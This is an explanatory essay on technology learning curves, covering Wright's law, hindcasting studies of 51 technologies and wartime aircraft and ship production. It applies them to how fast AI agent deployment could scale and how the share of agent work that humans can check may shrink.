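# What technology learning curves imply for how fast capable AI agents could be deployed at scale

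## Learning curves, inference and AI workers: the terms and the arithmetic

A learning curve is the pattern in which the cost of making one unit of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. An aircraft engineer described it in 1936, and computers, solar panels and batteries have followed it since. Running an AI model is also a product with a unit and a price: companies sell it by the fragment of text, and the price of a fragment has been coming down. If running AI keeps getting cheaper the way those other technologies did, how soon could there be millions of capable AI agents, and who would check their work? (An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human input.)

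AI agents already run for more hours than people work in at least one workplace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts agent running time in the company's research organisation at 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour, as of mid-August 2026. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked.

### The learning-curve formula

T. P. Wright was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, an American aircraft maker. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, describes how Wright plotted the cost of an aeroplane against its place in the production sequence and got a falling curve, which turned into a straight line on logarithmic axes. A straight line on those axes corresponds to the formula

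cost = first-unit cost × (cumulative production)^(−b)

where cumulative production means all units made so far, as distinct from units made this year, and b is a constant that differs from one technology to the next. Doubling cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), wherever on the curve the doubling happens. The percentage fall per doubling is the learning rate (no relation to the machine-learning setting of the same name):

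learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Engineers still use these two formulas in much the same form as Wright did. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for instance, applies them to the magnets and lasers of future fusion plants.

Wright's own learning rate was 20%, according to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021), and solar panels have had about the same rate, so 20% is a convenient example. At that rate, 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b ≈ 0.32. A tenfold fall in cost takes about 10.3 doublings, because 0.8^10.3 ≈ 0.1, and 2^10.3 is roughly 1,300. A product that costs $100 when the industry has made a thousand units will therefore cost $10 when the industry has made about 1.3 million.

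Small changes in the learning rate change that figure a lot. A tenfold fall takes about 90 times the cumulative output at a learning rate of 30%, but nearly four million times at 10%.

In a learning curve, time matters only through the growth of cumulative output. At a 20% learning rate, the tenfold fall in cost takes about ten years if cumulative output doubles every year, and a little over three if it grows tenfold every year. Young technologies tend to improve fast because an industry that has made only ten units can double its cumulative output in a week.

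In a learning curve, "cost" can mean either the cost of the latest unit or the average cost of every unit so far. GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of a cost guide from the US Government Accountability Office, uses the average. If the first 10 units average $100 and the learning rate is 10%, the first 20 average $90, so the second 10 average $80. Once output is large, both measures fall by nearly the same percentage with each doubling, but the newest unit always costs less than the average.

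### Why output might lower cost, and why it might not

Wright's explanation was partly that workers became more proficient with practice and were disrupted by fewer design changes. He also thought that a longer run spread the time for setting up machines over more aeroplanes, and that better tooling let less skilled workers do the job. Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?* describes a modern case from a car plant, where two neighbouring parts sometimes failed to fit. Staff traced the fault to variation in one moulded piece and fixed it by adjusting the chemistry of the plastic. They would probably not have found the fault without building a lot of cars.

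Some of Wright's reasons have as much to do with scale as with experience. Mishina points out that they match, almost item for item, Adam Smith's account of the pin factory, where large output allowed each worker to specialise. A big factory can have low unit costs from its first day. Since a growing industry increases its yearly and cumulative output together, price data alone rarely separate the effects of scale and experience.

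Sales can also pay for research. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) mentions a version of this in which experience leads firms to expect larger future production, which makes research into cheaper methods worth funding. All of these mechanisms can contribute to a loop that Our World in Data's *Learning curves* describes for solar panels, in which a lower price opens new uses, these raise demand, and the extra production lowers the price again. The same article names bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as products whose prices have not fallen this way.

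A rival rule holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much is produced. Forecasters call it Moore's law, after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years. Economists once modelled technical progress in general this way, as a function of time. Kenneth Arrow objected in 1962 that "trend projections are basically a confession of ignorance" and of no help to anyone choosing a policy, in a line that Geanakoplos quotes in *Arrow’s “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics*.

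The two rules can produce identical data. Clancy imagines a solar industry in which cost drops 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to production, and each 20% price cut doubles demand. The industry has made 0.4 megawatts of panels by 1976. By 1978 the price is 20% lower and the total has reached 0.8 megawatts; by 1980 the price has dropped another 20% and the total is 1.6 megawatts. A plot of price against cumulative output shows a perfect 20% learning curve, although the falling price caused the increase in production and nobody in this industry learned anything from making panels.

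If cost falls exponentially at rate m per year and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, then cost follows a learning curve with exponent b = m/g, whatever actually causes the cost to fall. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found roughly exponential growth of production in almost all of the 62 technologies it examined, which is why exponential trends in time and learning curves forecast cost about equally well.

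The same ambiguity arises for AI. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, reports that the amount of text AI models process has been growing about tenfold a year. If cumulative output grew at that pace, a 20% learning rate would cut cost by slightly more than half each year, and someone who saw only prices and dates could just as well attribute the fall to time. The two rules would give different predictions if growth in output changed pace. For example, if a government capped the number of agents that companies could run, cost would fall more slowly under the learning-curve rule but at the same rate as before under the time rule.

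### Tokens, training and inference

AI companies bill by the token, a fragment of text that a language model reads or writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token in English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Sellers usually quote prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input (the text a user supplies) and output (the text the model generates). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its most capable generally available model, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, $40 buys about 750,000 words of English output.

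Many models produce reasoning tokens, intermediate working that the user never sees, and OpenAI bills them as output. A model with a lower price per token can therefore cost more per task if it uses more tokens to reach the answer.

The token is also an awkward unit for a learning curve. Nagy and colleagues illustrate the general problem with the transistor. The performance of today's transistors has little in common with that of early ones, but each still counts as one unit. Likewise, a token from a 2026 model is a very different good from a token of the same length from a 2023 model.

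Companies use computing power to train a model and then to run it. In training, the developer runs huge numbers of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, to set the model's internal numbers, or weights. The total number of operations is the training compute. Inference is running the finished model to do work. The chips first process all the input tokens in parallel and store the results in memory. They then generate output tokens one at a time, using the stored results for each.

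Generating a token means moving the model's weights from memory into the processors, and for a model with a trillion weights that is around 500 gigabytes. Doing this for one user at a time would be very wasteful, so operators serve many requests in the same pass, and hundreds of users share each reading of the weights. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation, a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips benefits from adding requests up to about 870 at once if each has 8,000 tokens of input, but only up to 130 if each has 25,000. Agents tend to have long inputs (files, earlier steps, test results), so an agent uses more of a rack than a brief chat does, even for the same number of output tokens.

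A trained model's weights are a computer file, which a company can copy onto as many chips as it has. Epoch AI calls this "train-once-deploy-many". Developers commonly use tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model, but each running instance needs only a few dozen, so the cluster that trained the model can then run a great many copies of it. By contrast, the hundredth surgeon takes about as long to train as the first. Because one training run is enough for every copy, a developer can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on educating one person.

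Epoch AI also argues that more training makes each copy more productive. It models total output as proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute, and c is a constant of perhaps 1, though this value is very uncertain. If c = 1, a company that doubles both kinds of compute gets four times the output. This growth cannot continue indefinitely, because the trade between training and inference holds over a few orders of magnitude at most. The calculation also assumes that prices stay constant while output rises sharply.

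Training also complicates the learning curve. It is a one-off cost, so spreading it over more tokens lowers the average cost per token even if nobody gets better at training or running models. As long as the training cost dominates, each doubling of output halves that average. This would look like a 50% learning rate until the cost of running the model takes over.

### From the price of a token to the share of work checked

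A chain of five quantities connects cheap tokens to oversight: cost per token, tokens per task, chips available, the number of AI workers those chips can run, and the share of their work that someone checks.

Cost per token times tokens per task gives the cost of a task. The second factor can grow while the first shrinks, because people hand over bigger jobs as models improve. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) covers users of Codex, the company's coding agent. By May 2026 about 70% of the individual users in its sample had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour, and about a quarter had made one that would take more than eight. (A language model estimated these durations, so they are rough.)

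The supply of chips limits how many AI agents can be deployed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and its growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. Deployment depends on inference capacity, the number of tokens a stock of chips can produce per second or per day. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. Not all chips are available for inference, because companies reserve many for training and experiments.

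An AI worker is the amount of running AI that matches one full-time person's output on tasks the AI can do. The number of AI workers is inference capacity in tokens per day, divided by the tokens needed to match one person's working day. The tokens needed are hard to estimate, and Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* tries two approaches. If people think at about 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to some 240,000 tokens. But GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day. The highest daily figure is more than thirty times the lowest, and this uncertainty carries over to any estimate of the number of AI workers, including Epoch AI's own central estimate of 7 million for OpenAI. Because the definition covers only tasks the AI can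 do, seven million AI workers could not fill seven million jobs if every job includes some task that the model fails at.

An AI worker is a measure of output, so it differs from a running agent. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday counts the hours agents run, and an agent may do a week's work in one of those hours or make no progress.

Oversight capacity is the amount of AI work that people and automated checkers can examine well enough to catch and correct errors. The supervision ratio is the number of agents per human overseer on duty. Coverage is the share of AI work that is checked.

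Suppose a firm runs 1,000 AI workers, each a single agent, and employs 50 overseers, who can each examine four AI workdays of output per day. The supervision ratio is 20, oversight capacity is 200 AI workdays per day, and coverage is at most 20%. If the number of AI workers grows 3.4-fold in a year, in step with inference capacity, while the number and speed of overseers stay the same, the ratio rises to 68 and coverage falls below 6%. To return to 20%, the firm would need 170 overseers, the same 50 working 3.4 times as fast, or automated checkers good enough to examine another 480 AI workdays per day.

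Real agents also take up human time while they work. In the six months before OpenAI's report, more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. An overseer steering one agent is not checking the output of another, so a supervision ratio on paper can overstate how much oversight agents get. By June 2026, the heaviest 1% of Codex users inside OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours in a day. That is seven or eight agents at a time if all the work fell within an eight-hour shift, though some of it presumably ran overnight with nobody on duty.

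Agents can now also direct other agents. Anthropic found in its own testing that Claude Fable 5.2 could coordinate hundreds of subagents, and in some cases more than a thousand. A person who starts one such job has a supervision ratio in the hundreds or higher, and will probably see little of the work beyond what the lead agent reports.

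## Fifty-one technologies: how well past costs predict later ones

Researchers test learning curves by hindcasting. They fit a formula to the costs up to some past year, use it to forecast costs in later years, and compare the forecasts with the actual costs. This is a harder test than fitting the whole record, because a formula with enough adjustable constants can fit almost any past data and still forecast badly.

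Three large tests use overlapping data, most of it from the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute. The database holds yearly costs (in some cases prices) for chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and a few other products such as beer. Because the tests share so many products, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent tests would be.

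### Six formulas on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures for each technology, and tried six formulas. The first three were Moore's law, the learning curve (usually called Wright's law in this literature) and a variant of the learning curve that uses cumulative production a year earlier. The fourth, from C. Goddard, makes cost depend on the industry's annual production, as it would if economies of scale alone explained costs. The fifth combines annual and cumulative production, and the sixth combines time and cumulative production.

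The economist William Nordhaus proposed the formula that combines time and cumulative production. It fitted past costs well but made large and erratic errors on later ones, so Nagy and colleagues left it out of their ranking. For the other five formulas, they measured 37,745 forecast errors, each as the square root of the error in the logarithm of cost. This measure started at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 for each further year ahead. A typical forecast was therefore off by about 10% at one year, 50% at ten years and nearly a factor of three at twenty years.

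The learning curve gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula did worst at short horizons, and Nagy and colleagues infer from this that experience lowers costs beyond the effect of scale. But Goddard's formula was not far behind the others, so scale probably matters a lot too. The choice of technology affected forecast errors about ten times as much as the choice of formula. Some of the smallest errors were for beer and aluminium, whose costs fell by only a few per cent a year.

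### A model in yearly changes

Nagy and colleagues fitted a trend line to the level of cost. If the latest price happens to lie well above such a line, the forecast for next year is a sudden drop back to it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started each forecast from the latest cost instead and modelled the change from one year to the next. Their version of Moore's law is

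y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + noise

where y is the natural logarithm of cost and μ is its average yearly change, a negative number if the technology is getting cheaper. Lafond and colleagues wrote the learning curve in the same way:

y(t) − y(t−1) = ω[x(t) − x(t−1)] + noise

Here x is the logarithm of cumulative production, and ω is the negative of the learning exponent b. The change in cost over a year is proportional to the growth in cumulative production, plus a random shock.

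Shocks in this model are permanent. If a shortage of raw materials pushes the price up 10% this year, the forecast for every later year also rises 10%. In a line fitted to levels, the same shock would be gone by next year. Farmer and Lafond found that the model fitted to changes forecast better on average, especially at short horizons.

They began with 66 technologies, discarded 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, and made forecasts for the other 53. Each forecast used only the five most recent yearly changes, which takes six years of data. They chose such a short history so that they could make many forecasts, 6,391 in all, at horizons of up to 20 years. Lafond and colleagues then used 51 of the 53, leaving out DNA sequencing, for which they had no production figures, and the electric range, whose production had not grown. Their forecasts used the actual later values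 of cumulative production, so the test covers the link between output and cost but not how hard it is to forecast output.

Learning rates across the 51 products range from 5% for wind turbines to 86% for cars, with a median of 34%. These rates are converted from the exponents that Lafond and colleagues list. About half fall between 23% (solar panels) and 45% (transistors). Cutting cost tenfold requires cumulative output to grow about 47-fold at the median rate, compared with 1,300-fold at the textbook rate of 20%. Lafond and colleagues think the classic examples at 20% are "almost surely symptoms of a sample bias".

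The highest rates are partly an artefact. Nobody has a record of everything an industry made before the data begin, so Lafond and colleagues estimated it by assuming that output had always grown at the rate seen in the data. For a product that grows slowly, this adds a huge starting stock, and doublings become very rare. Milk has a learning rate of 83%, but its cumulative production grows by only 0.7% a year and would take about a century to double. (For milk and cars the database also tracks a measure of performance in place of cost.)

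### How the error grows with the horizon

If output grows steadily, both versions of the model lead to the same formula for forecast error:

expected squared error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The error is measured in the logarithm of cost. σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used.

The τ term in the formula comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock with variance σ², so τ years add τσ². The τ²/m term comes from past shocks, which distort the forecaster's estimate of the trend. The forecaster averages m noisy changes, so the estimate has variance σ²/m. Extending it over τ years multiplies its error by τ and the squared error by τ². The two terms are equal when τ = m, and for longer forecasts most of the expected squared error comes from the error in the estimated trend.

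Suppose a product costs $100 today, its cost has been falling by about 11% a year (μ = −0.12), and σ is 0.15. Solar panels have had roughly these values of μ and σ. The forecasts below use m = 5.

| Years ahead | τ + τ²/5 | Standard error (log cost) | Central forecast | Range with a two-in-three chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.16 | $89 | $75 to $105 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.47 | $55 | $34 to $88 |
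| 10 | 30 | 0.82 | $30 | $13 to $68 |

A 95% range for the tenth year would run from about $6 to $150, so the product might cost more than it does today. With 33 past changes instead of five, the two-in-three range for that year narrows to between $18 and $52. More history could not narrow it much further, because the ten future shocks would still be unpredictable.

Even these ranges are too narrow for real technologies. Shocks tend to persist, so one bad year often follows another, and the squared errors Farmer and Lafond observed were about twice what the simple formula implies. Estimating σ from only five changes adds further uncertainty. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for both problems, the formula matched the real errors well at horizons from one to twenty years. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, though few of their series were long enough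 to test this.

Longer histories gave better forecasts, up to the 16 yearly changes that Farmer and Lafond could test with a reasonable number of technologies. If trends had broken often, older data would have misled forecasters, and they would have done better to ignore it. Some of the series do contain breaks, but evidently too few to make the past useless.

Language models have had commercial prices for only a few years, so they are in much the same position as the five-change example. Collecting prices every month would not help much in estimating the trend. In this model, the estimated trend is the last log price minus the first, divided by the years between them. The prices in between don't affect that estimate, though they do help in estimating σ.

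Technologies that improve faster do so less steadily. Farmer and Lafond fitted a line to their 53 technologies and found that σ was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost. Suppose the price of some AI service has halved every year for five years and is now $100. The line gives σ ≈ 0.55, so the central forecast for five years ahead is about $3, with a two-in-three range of about $0.55 to $18. A curved fit to the same data gives σ ≈ 0.39 and a range of about $0.90 to $11. With either fit, the price probably falls a long way, but a company planning its workforce would want to know whether an agent will cost a sixth of today's price or less than a hundredth. If the price has been falling by much more than half each year, the calculation extrapolates beyond the data, because the fastest of the 53, DNA sequencing, fell by about 57% a year.

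### Why time and output give the same forecast

In the model of yearly changes, the two rules also coincide when growth is steady. If x(t) − x(t−1) is the same number r every year, the learning-curve equation becomes Moore's law with μ = ωr, and both the central forecast and the error match. For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues got a yearly change in log cost of −0.1209 from the learning curve with constant growth and −0.1213 from the time trend.

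Cumulative output usually grows steadily even when yearly production does not, because one bad year hardly changes a total built up over decades. Annual growth in magnesium production had a standard deviation of 0.63 in log terms, compared with 0.21 for cumulative production. This steadiness makes it hard to estimate ω, which measures how cost responds to output. The error formula of Lafond and colleagues implies that learning-curve forecasts are more accurate when past growth has varied a lot. In their tests, learning-curve forecasts were only slightly more accurate than time-trend forecasts, even when the learning-curve forecasts used the true future output.

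The two rules give different forecasts only if the growth rate of output changes. Suppose cumulative output has been doubling every year while cost fell by 20% a year, and then growth slows so that output doubles only every two years. Under the learning curve, cost then falls by 20% every two years, or about 11% a year, while under the time rule it keeps falling by 20% a year. After four years, the forecasts are 64% and 41% of the starting cost. With σ = 0.15, the gap would take about seven years to reach two standard errors, even for someone who knew the past trend exactly.

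Nagy and colleagues said that their database contained too few breaks in growth to settle the question. It was still open in November 2026, according to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026). Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of Second World War production as evidence that raising demand lowers prices, but that a plain time trend predicts them about as well. They also expect a break in the growth of solar power. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth must slow before then. Forecasts of solar costs already differ somewhat depending on the rule used.

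A learning-curve forecast of cost at a given date also needs a forecast of output, which can be very uncertain. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) predicts how technologies spread by fitting S-shaped curves. Its 90% range for solar generation in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16. If cumulative production were uncertain by the same factor, or four doublings, then at a 20% learning rate the cost at the low end of production would be 2.4 times the cost at the high end. Errors in the cost model would add to this uncertainty.

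### Cause, bias and selection

Lafond and colleagues did not try to solve the problem of reverse causality, in which falling prices raise output, as in Clancy's imagined solar industry. They say they kept to the simplest case to develop the method, and that the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established but the causal link is not.

Nordhaus raised a related objection in a 2009 paper, *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*. He argued that costs also fall for reasons unrelated to a product's own output, such as advances in other industries or in basic science. A fitted learning curve attributes these falls to experience, so estimated learning rates are generally too high. Growing demand adds to the overestimate, because some of the extra output results from the outside progress.

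Suppose cost falls at rate h for reasons other than learning and at rate b × g because of learning, where b is the true learning exponent and g is the growth rate of cumulative output. The fitted exponent is then (h + bg)/g, or b + h/g, which is larger than b whenever h is positive. If h = 5% a year, g = 20% a year and b = 0.1, the true learning rate is about 7%, but the fitted exponent is 0.35, which implies a learning rate of about 22%.

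This bias doesn't affect a forecast as long as growth stays at 20% a year. Multiplying the fitted exponent by g gives h + bg, the true rate of decline, which is 7% a year. That may be why learning curves can pass hindcasting tests even if they are wrong about what makes costs fall. If a government cut growth to 10% a year, however, the fitted curve would predict that costs fall 3.5% a year, but the true figure would be 6%. Likewise, if AI prices fall largely because of outside progress, a cap on the number of agents would slow the fall by less than a learning curve implies, and a subsidy would speed it up by less.

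Nordhaus's model, which mixes time and output, attempts to estimate h and b separately, but its erratic forecasts led Nagy and colleagues to agree with him that the two are hard to separate. Not all corrections go in the direction Nordhaus expected. *Bending the learning curve* (Witajewski-Baltvilks and colleagues, 2015) re-estimated learning rates with a method that allows for the effect of cost on demand, and concluded that the rate for solar panels should be higher. This is one correction for one technology, so it does little to weaken the general argument.

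The choice of technologies is a weakness in all three tests. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find, and their ten-year minimum excluded any product that failed sooner. Many of the chemicals come from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that improve, so they discarded 13 technologies, including crude oil, maize, petrol and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their series. But they used each product's whole record to decide, and a forecaster in the middle of that record could not have known which technologies would go on improving. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of machines that split water to make hydrogen, warns against assuming a learning curve for emerging technologies and also cites nuclear reactors as a case where costs rose with experience.

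Farmer and Lafond checked whether their results depended on particular products. They removed about half of the technologies at random, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that forecast errors grew with the horizon in much the same way. This shows that no small group of products produced the result, but it cannot correct for a bias that all 53 share. Lafond and colleagues accept that sample bias is likely to be strong, and say they know of no better database. The comparison with AI has its own selection problem, because few people would fit learning curves to language-model prices if those prices had not already fallen.

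Selection of this kind should make forecasts look too optimistic, but recent forecasts of energy costs have been too pessimistic. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test that compared expert judgement with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, published by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reports that the median forecasts for 2019 were too high for five of the six technologies. New climate policies may have sped up the decline, and Elena Verdolini, one of the researchers, said it remained to be seen whether the faster pace would last.

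The latest test, by Baumgärtner and Farmer, uses about 20,000 data points on solar power in 65 countries and onshore wind in 68. They fitted their models to five-year windows and forecast how far each country's installation and other non-equipment costs would differ from the world average. Two years ahead, the correlation between forecast and outcome was about 0.78 for solar and 0.63 for wind. They did not retest the worldwide trends, because two short series are too few for a meaningful test. They report that actual renewable costs have mostly fallen within the 95% ranges of earlier forecasts made with Farmer and Lafond's error method.

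Their data also show how a steady fall in cost can slow. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades. If turbines and these other costs each make up half the total at the start, the total falls by 2% in the first year. After twenty years, turbines make up less than a third of the total, which then falls by only about 1.2% a year, even though turbines are still getting 4% cheaper each year.

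## Wartime aircraft and ships: what a sudden rise in output does to cost

T. P. Wright based his 1936 curve on very few aeroplanes. According to Mishina, Wright had collected data for years, but one of his production sequences covered fewer than 150 planes and the other fewer than 40. Wright tracked labour, materials and overheads, and Benkard notes in *Learning and Forgetting* that all three fell as cumulative output rose. Wright's rate, a fall of 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, became the standard figure among engineers.

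Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Wright ran American aircraft production during the Second World War and reputedly used his rule to forecast costs. Government negotiators also used it when they bargained with aircraft makers.

### Orders that did not depend on price

In peacetime, falling prices can raise output, and output usually grows so steadily that nobody can separate the effect of experience on cost from the effect of time. The war removed much of both problems, so *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses it as a natural experiment.

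American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942 because of events at the front, not because weapons had become cheap. In 1943 a War Department review board wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". The official criteria for placing contracts went from twelve in 1940, including speed of delivery, quality and price, to three by March 1942: speed, saving the best factories for the hardest jobs, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery.

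Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and cut production sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car kept falling more or less throughout. If they had depended on the monthly rate of production, they should have risen again when Ford cut production.

The experiment has flaws. A firm that learned fast could hope for repeat orders, and the government may have favoured the cheaper of two aircraft that could do the same job. Firms also had little reason to economise, because officials renegotiated contracts afterwards to leave a profit of typically 5 to 13%. Experience might therefore lower costs faster in a firm that keeps the savings.

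### How much of the fall came from experience

Lafond and colleagues assume that cost depends on both cumulative production Z and time t:

cost = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

Taking logarithms and looking at changes from one month to the next gives

change in log cost = −a − b × (change in log Z) + noise

This equation adds a constant, a, to the learning-curve equation for the 51 technologies. The constant is the monthly fall in cost that would happen even if cumulative production did not increase.

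Two months with different growth show how to separate the effect of experience from that of time. Suppose log Z rises by 0.30 in one month and by 0.05 in a later one, while log cost falls by 0.06 and 0.02. Log Z rose by 0.25 more in the first month and log cost fell by 0.04 more, so b = 0.04/0.25 = 0.16. In the slower month, experience accounts for 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.008 of the fall, which leaves a = 0.012 for time. If log Z had risen by the same amount in both months, any combination of a and b that gave the right total would have fitted equally well.

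They applied this to three sets of data. The first has monthly labour hours for 152 products or product-and-factory pairs: 124 series for aircraft, 23 from Ford's archives (mostly vehicles) and five for ships. The second has an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third contains price indices for War Department contracts. The learning rates below are converted from their exponents.

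| Data | Learning rate if time is ignored | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in labour hours and somewhat less than half of the fall in the two broader measures of cost. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), describes this as "roughly similar proportions". The monthly rate of production made almost no difference once the model included experience and time.

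The proportions are less certain than the table suggests. The result for contract prices narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it excludes the Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other ordinary goods and whose prices rose. If each branch has its own time trend, the estimated effect of experience on contract prices disappears, though the margin of error is wide. For labour hours, time has a much smaller role when the model is fitted to levels instead of changes. Nobody knows exactly how much of each product firms had made before the war, so Lafond and colleagues tried many assumptions. Only implausible ones raised time's share above about 70%.

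The time trend is also hard to interpret. It measures progress that did not follow a product's own output, and in the labour data this progress was 2.2% a month, or about 23% a year, far faster than ordinary peacetime progress. Some of it probably came from the war effort too, through new machinery or the rapid growth of federal research, and may well not have happened without the mobilisation. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research figures for each product, and their tests of whether total war production lowered the cost of individual products gave inconsistent results.

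### Labour hours and the price of a bomber

The largest wartime improvements were in labour hours, which are a poor guide to cost. In September 1941 Boeing's Seattle plant delivered five B-17 bombers of the type it was about to mass-produce, and each airframe took 142,837 hours of direct labour. By August 1944 an airframe took 15,316 hours, a fall of 89%. The price the government paid fell by only 40%, from $242,200 for the first of these planes to $144,824 for the last. Mishina explains that materials made up most of the cost of a complete aircraft. The later planes were also better, so the fall in price somewhat understates the improvement.

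The same gap appears in Lafond and colleagues' data. Labour hours fell by an average of 6.6% a month, while the two broader measures of cost fell by 0.8%. One reason is that most of the labour series come from aircraft production, which improved unusually fast. Another may be that factories were adding machinery, which saves labour but costs money.

### The Liberty ships

The dispute over the Liberty ships centres on machinery. The ships were cargo vessels that American yards built in huge numbers to a standard design. The best-known data cover 2,458 of them, from December 1941 to December 1944. Labour hours per ship fell substantially over that period. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the fall to learning by workers and by the yards as organisations, and the ships became a textbook case of such learning.

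Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used wartime records in the National Archives to find data that earlier work had lacked on investment in physical capital and the quality of the ships. Including capital changed the estimated rate of learning considerably. Lafond and colleagues interpret his results as showing that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning, and that most of the gain in labour productivity came from more capital.

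If a shipyard installs more cranes every few months, hours per ship will fall as cumulative output rises, even if nobody there has learned anything. The same could happen at a software firm that spends more on AI agents each month. Its human hours per feature would fall as its total output grew, and a learning curve fitted to those hours would partly measure the effect of higher spending on computing.

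A. D. Searle, the statistician who first published the ship data, found that the rate at which hours fell differed more between yards than between types of vessel built in the same yard. That suggests management mattered, and it is a reason to be wary of assigning one learning rate to a whole industry.

Thompson's quality data also indicate that the yards achieved part of their measured productivity gain at the expense of quality. Hours per ship doesn't account for differences in quality, so time saved by hasty work counts as a productivity gain.

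### Experience that wears off

The standard formula treats experience as permanent, so a plane built thirty years ago lowers today's cost as much as one built last month. Benkard tested this assumption on the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar. Lockheed built 250 of these airliners between 1970 and 1984, at rates that varied between 4 and 42 a year.

At first the TriStar followed the textbook. Labour per plane fell by about 30% with each doubling, and the 112th plane took about a sixth as many hours as the first. Then hours started to rise, and they reached a second peak at plane 181, in March 1980. Benkard considered a strike in 1977, the rate of production and the cost of adjusting the workforce, but none of these explained the rise well. A model in which experience wears off did:

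E(t) = δ × E(t−1) + q(t−1)

E is the stock of experience at the start of a month, q is the number of planes finished in the previous month, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. Benkard estimated δ at 0.96, which means about 39% of the stock disappears over a year (1 − 0.96^12 ≈ 0.39).

The loss could come from workers leaving or changing jobs, even if none of them forgot anything. Lockheed laid off workers when orders fell and often could not get the same people back. Under the union contract, senior employees could also claim better positions as they opened, so one vacancy might move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn.

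If this model is right, steady production eventually stops lowering cost. With output constant at q planes a month, the stock of experience E levels off at 25 months' worth of output, where the monthly loss, 0.04 × E, equals q. The firm then loses experience as fast as it gains it, however many planes it has built. To keep cutting cost through experience, it has to keep raising its rate of production.

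Wartime evidence on forgetting is mixed. Early studies found heavy forgetting in the shipyards, but *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson 2007) found much lower rates using archival data. At Boeing, hours per B-17 rose by 39% in the last four months of 1944, while the company was cutting output and converting the plant to another bomber. Forgetting at Benkard's rate cannot explain a rise that large. Even if Boeing had built nothing in those months, it would have kept 85% of its experience, which at his highest learning rate (40%) implies a rise of about 13%. The conversion probably caused much of the increase.

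How much a firm forgets may depend on where it keeps its knowledge. *Learning by Doing*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a car plant whose second shift started with fewer defects than the first shift was producing at the time. Much of what the plant had learned was evidently in its equipment and procedures, not only in the people who had been there from the start.

AI has features of both cases. Staff turnover does not erase a model's weights, but the people who run and check AI systems can leave, and the systems they work with also change. When Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the TriStar, Benkard's estimates implied that only about 70% of production tasks overlapped between the two versions, even though the same plants built both. Reviewers who have learned how one model tends to fail may likewise have to relearn some of this for the next model.

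### What a fast build-out can buy

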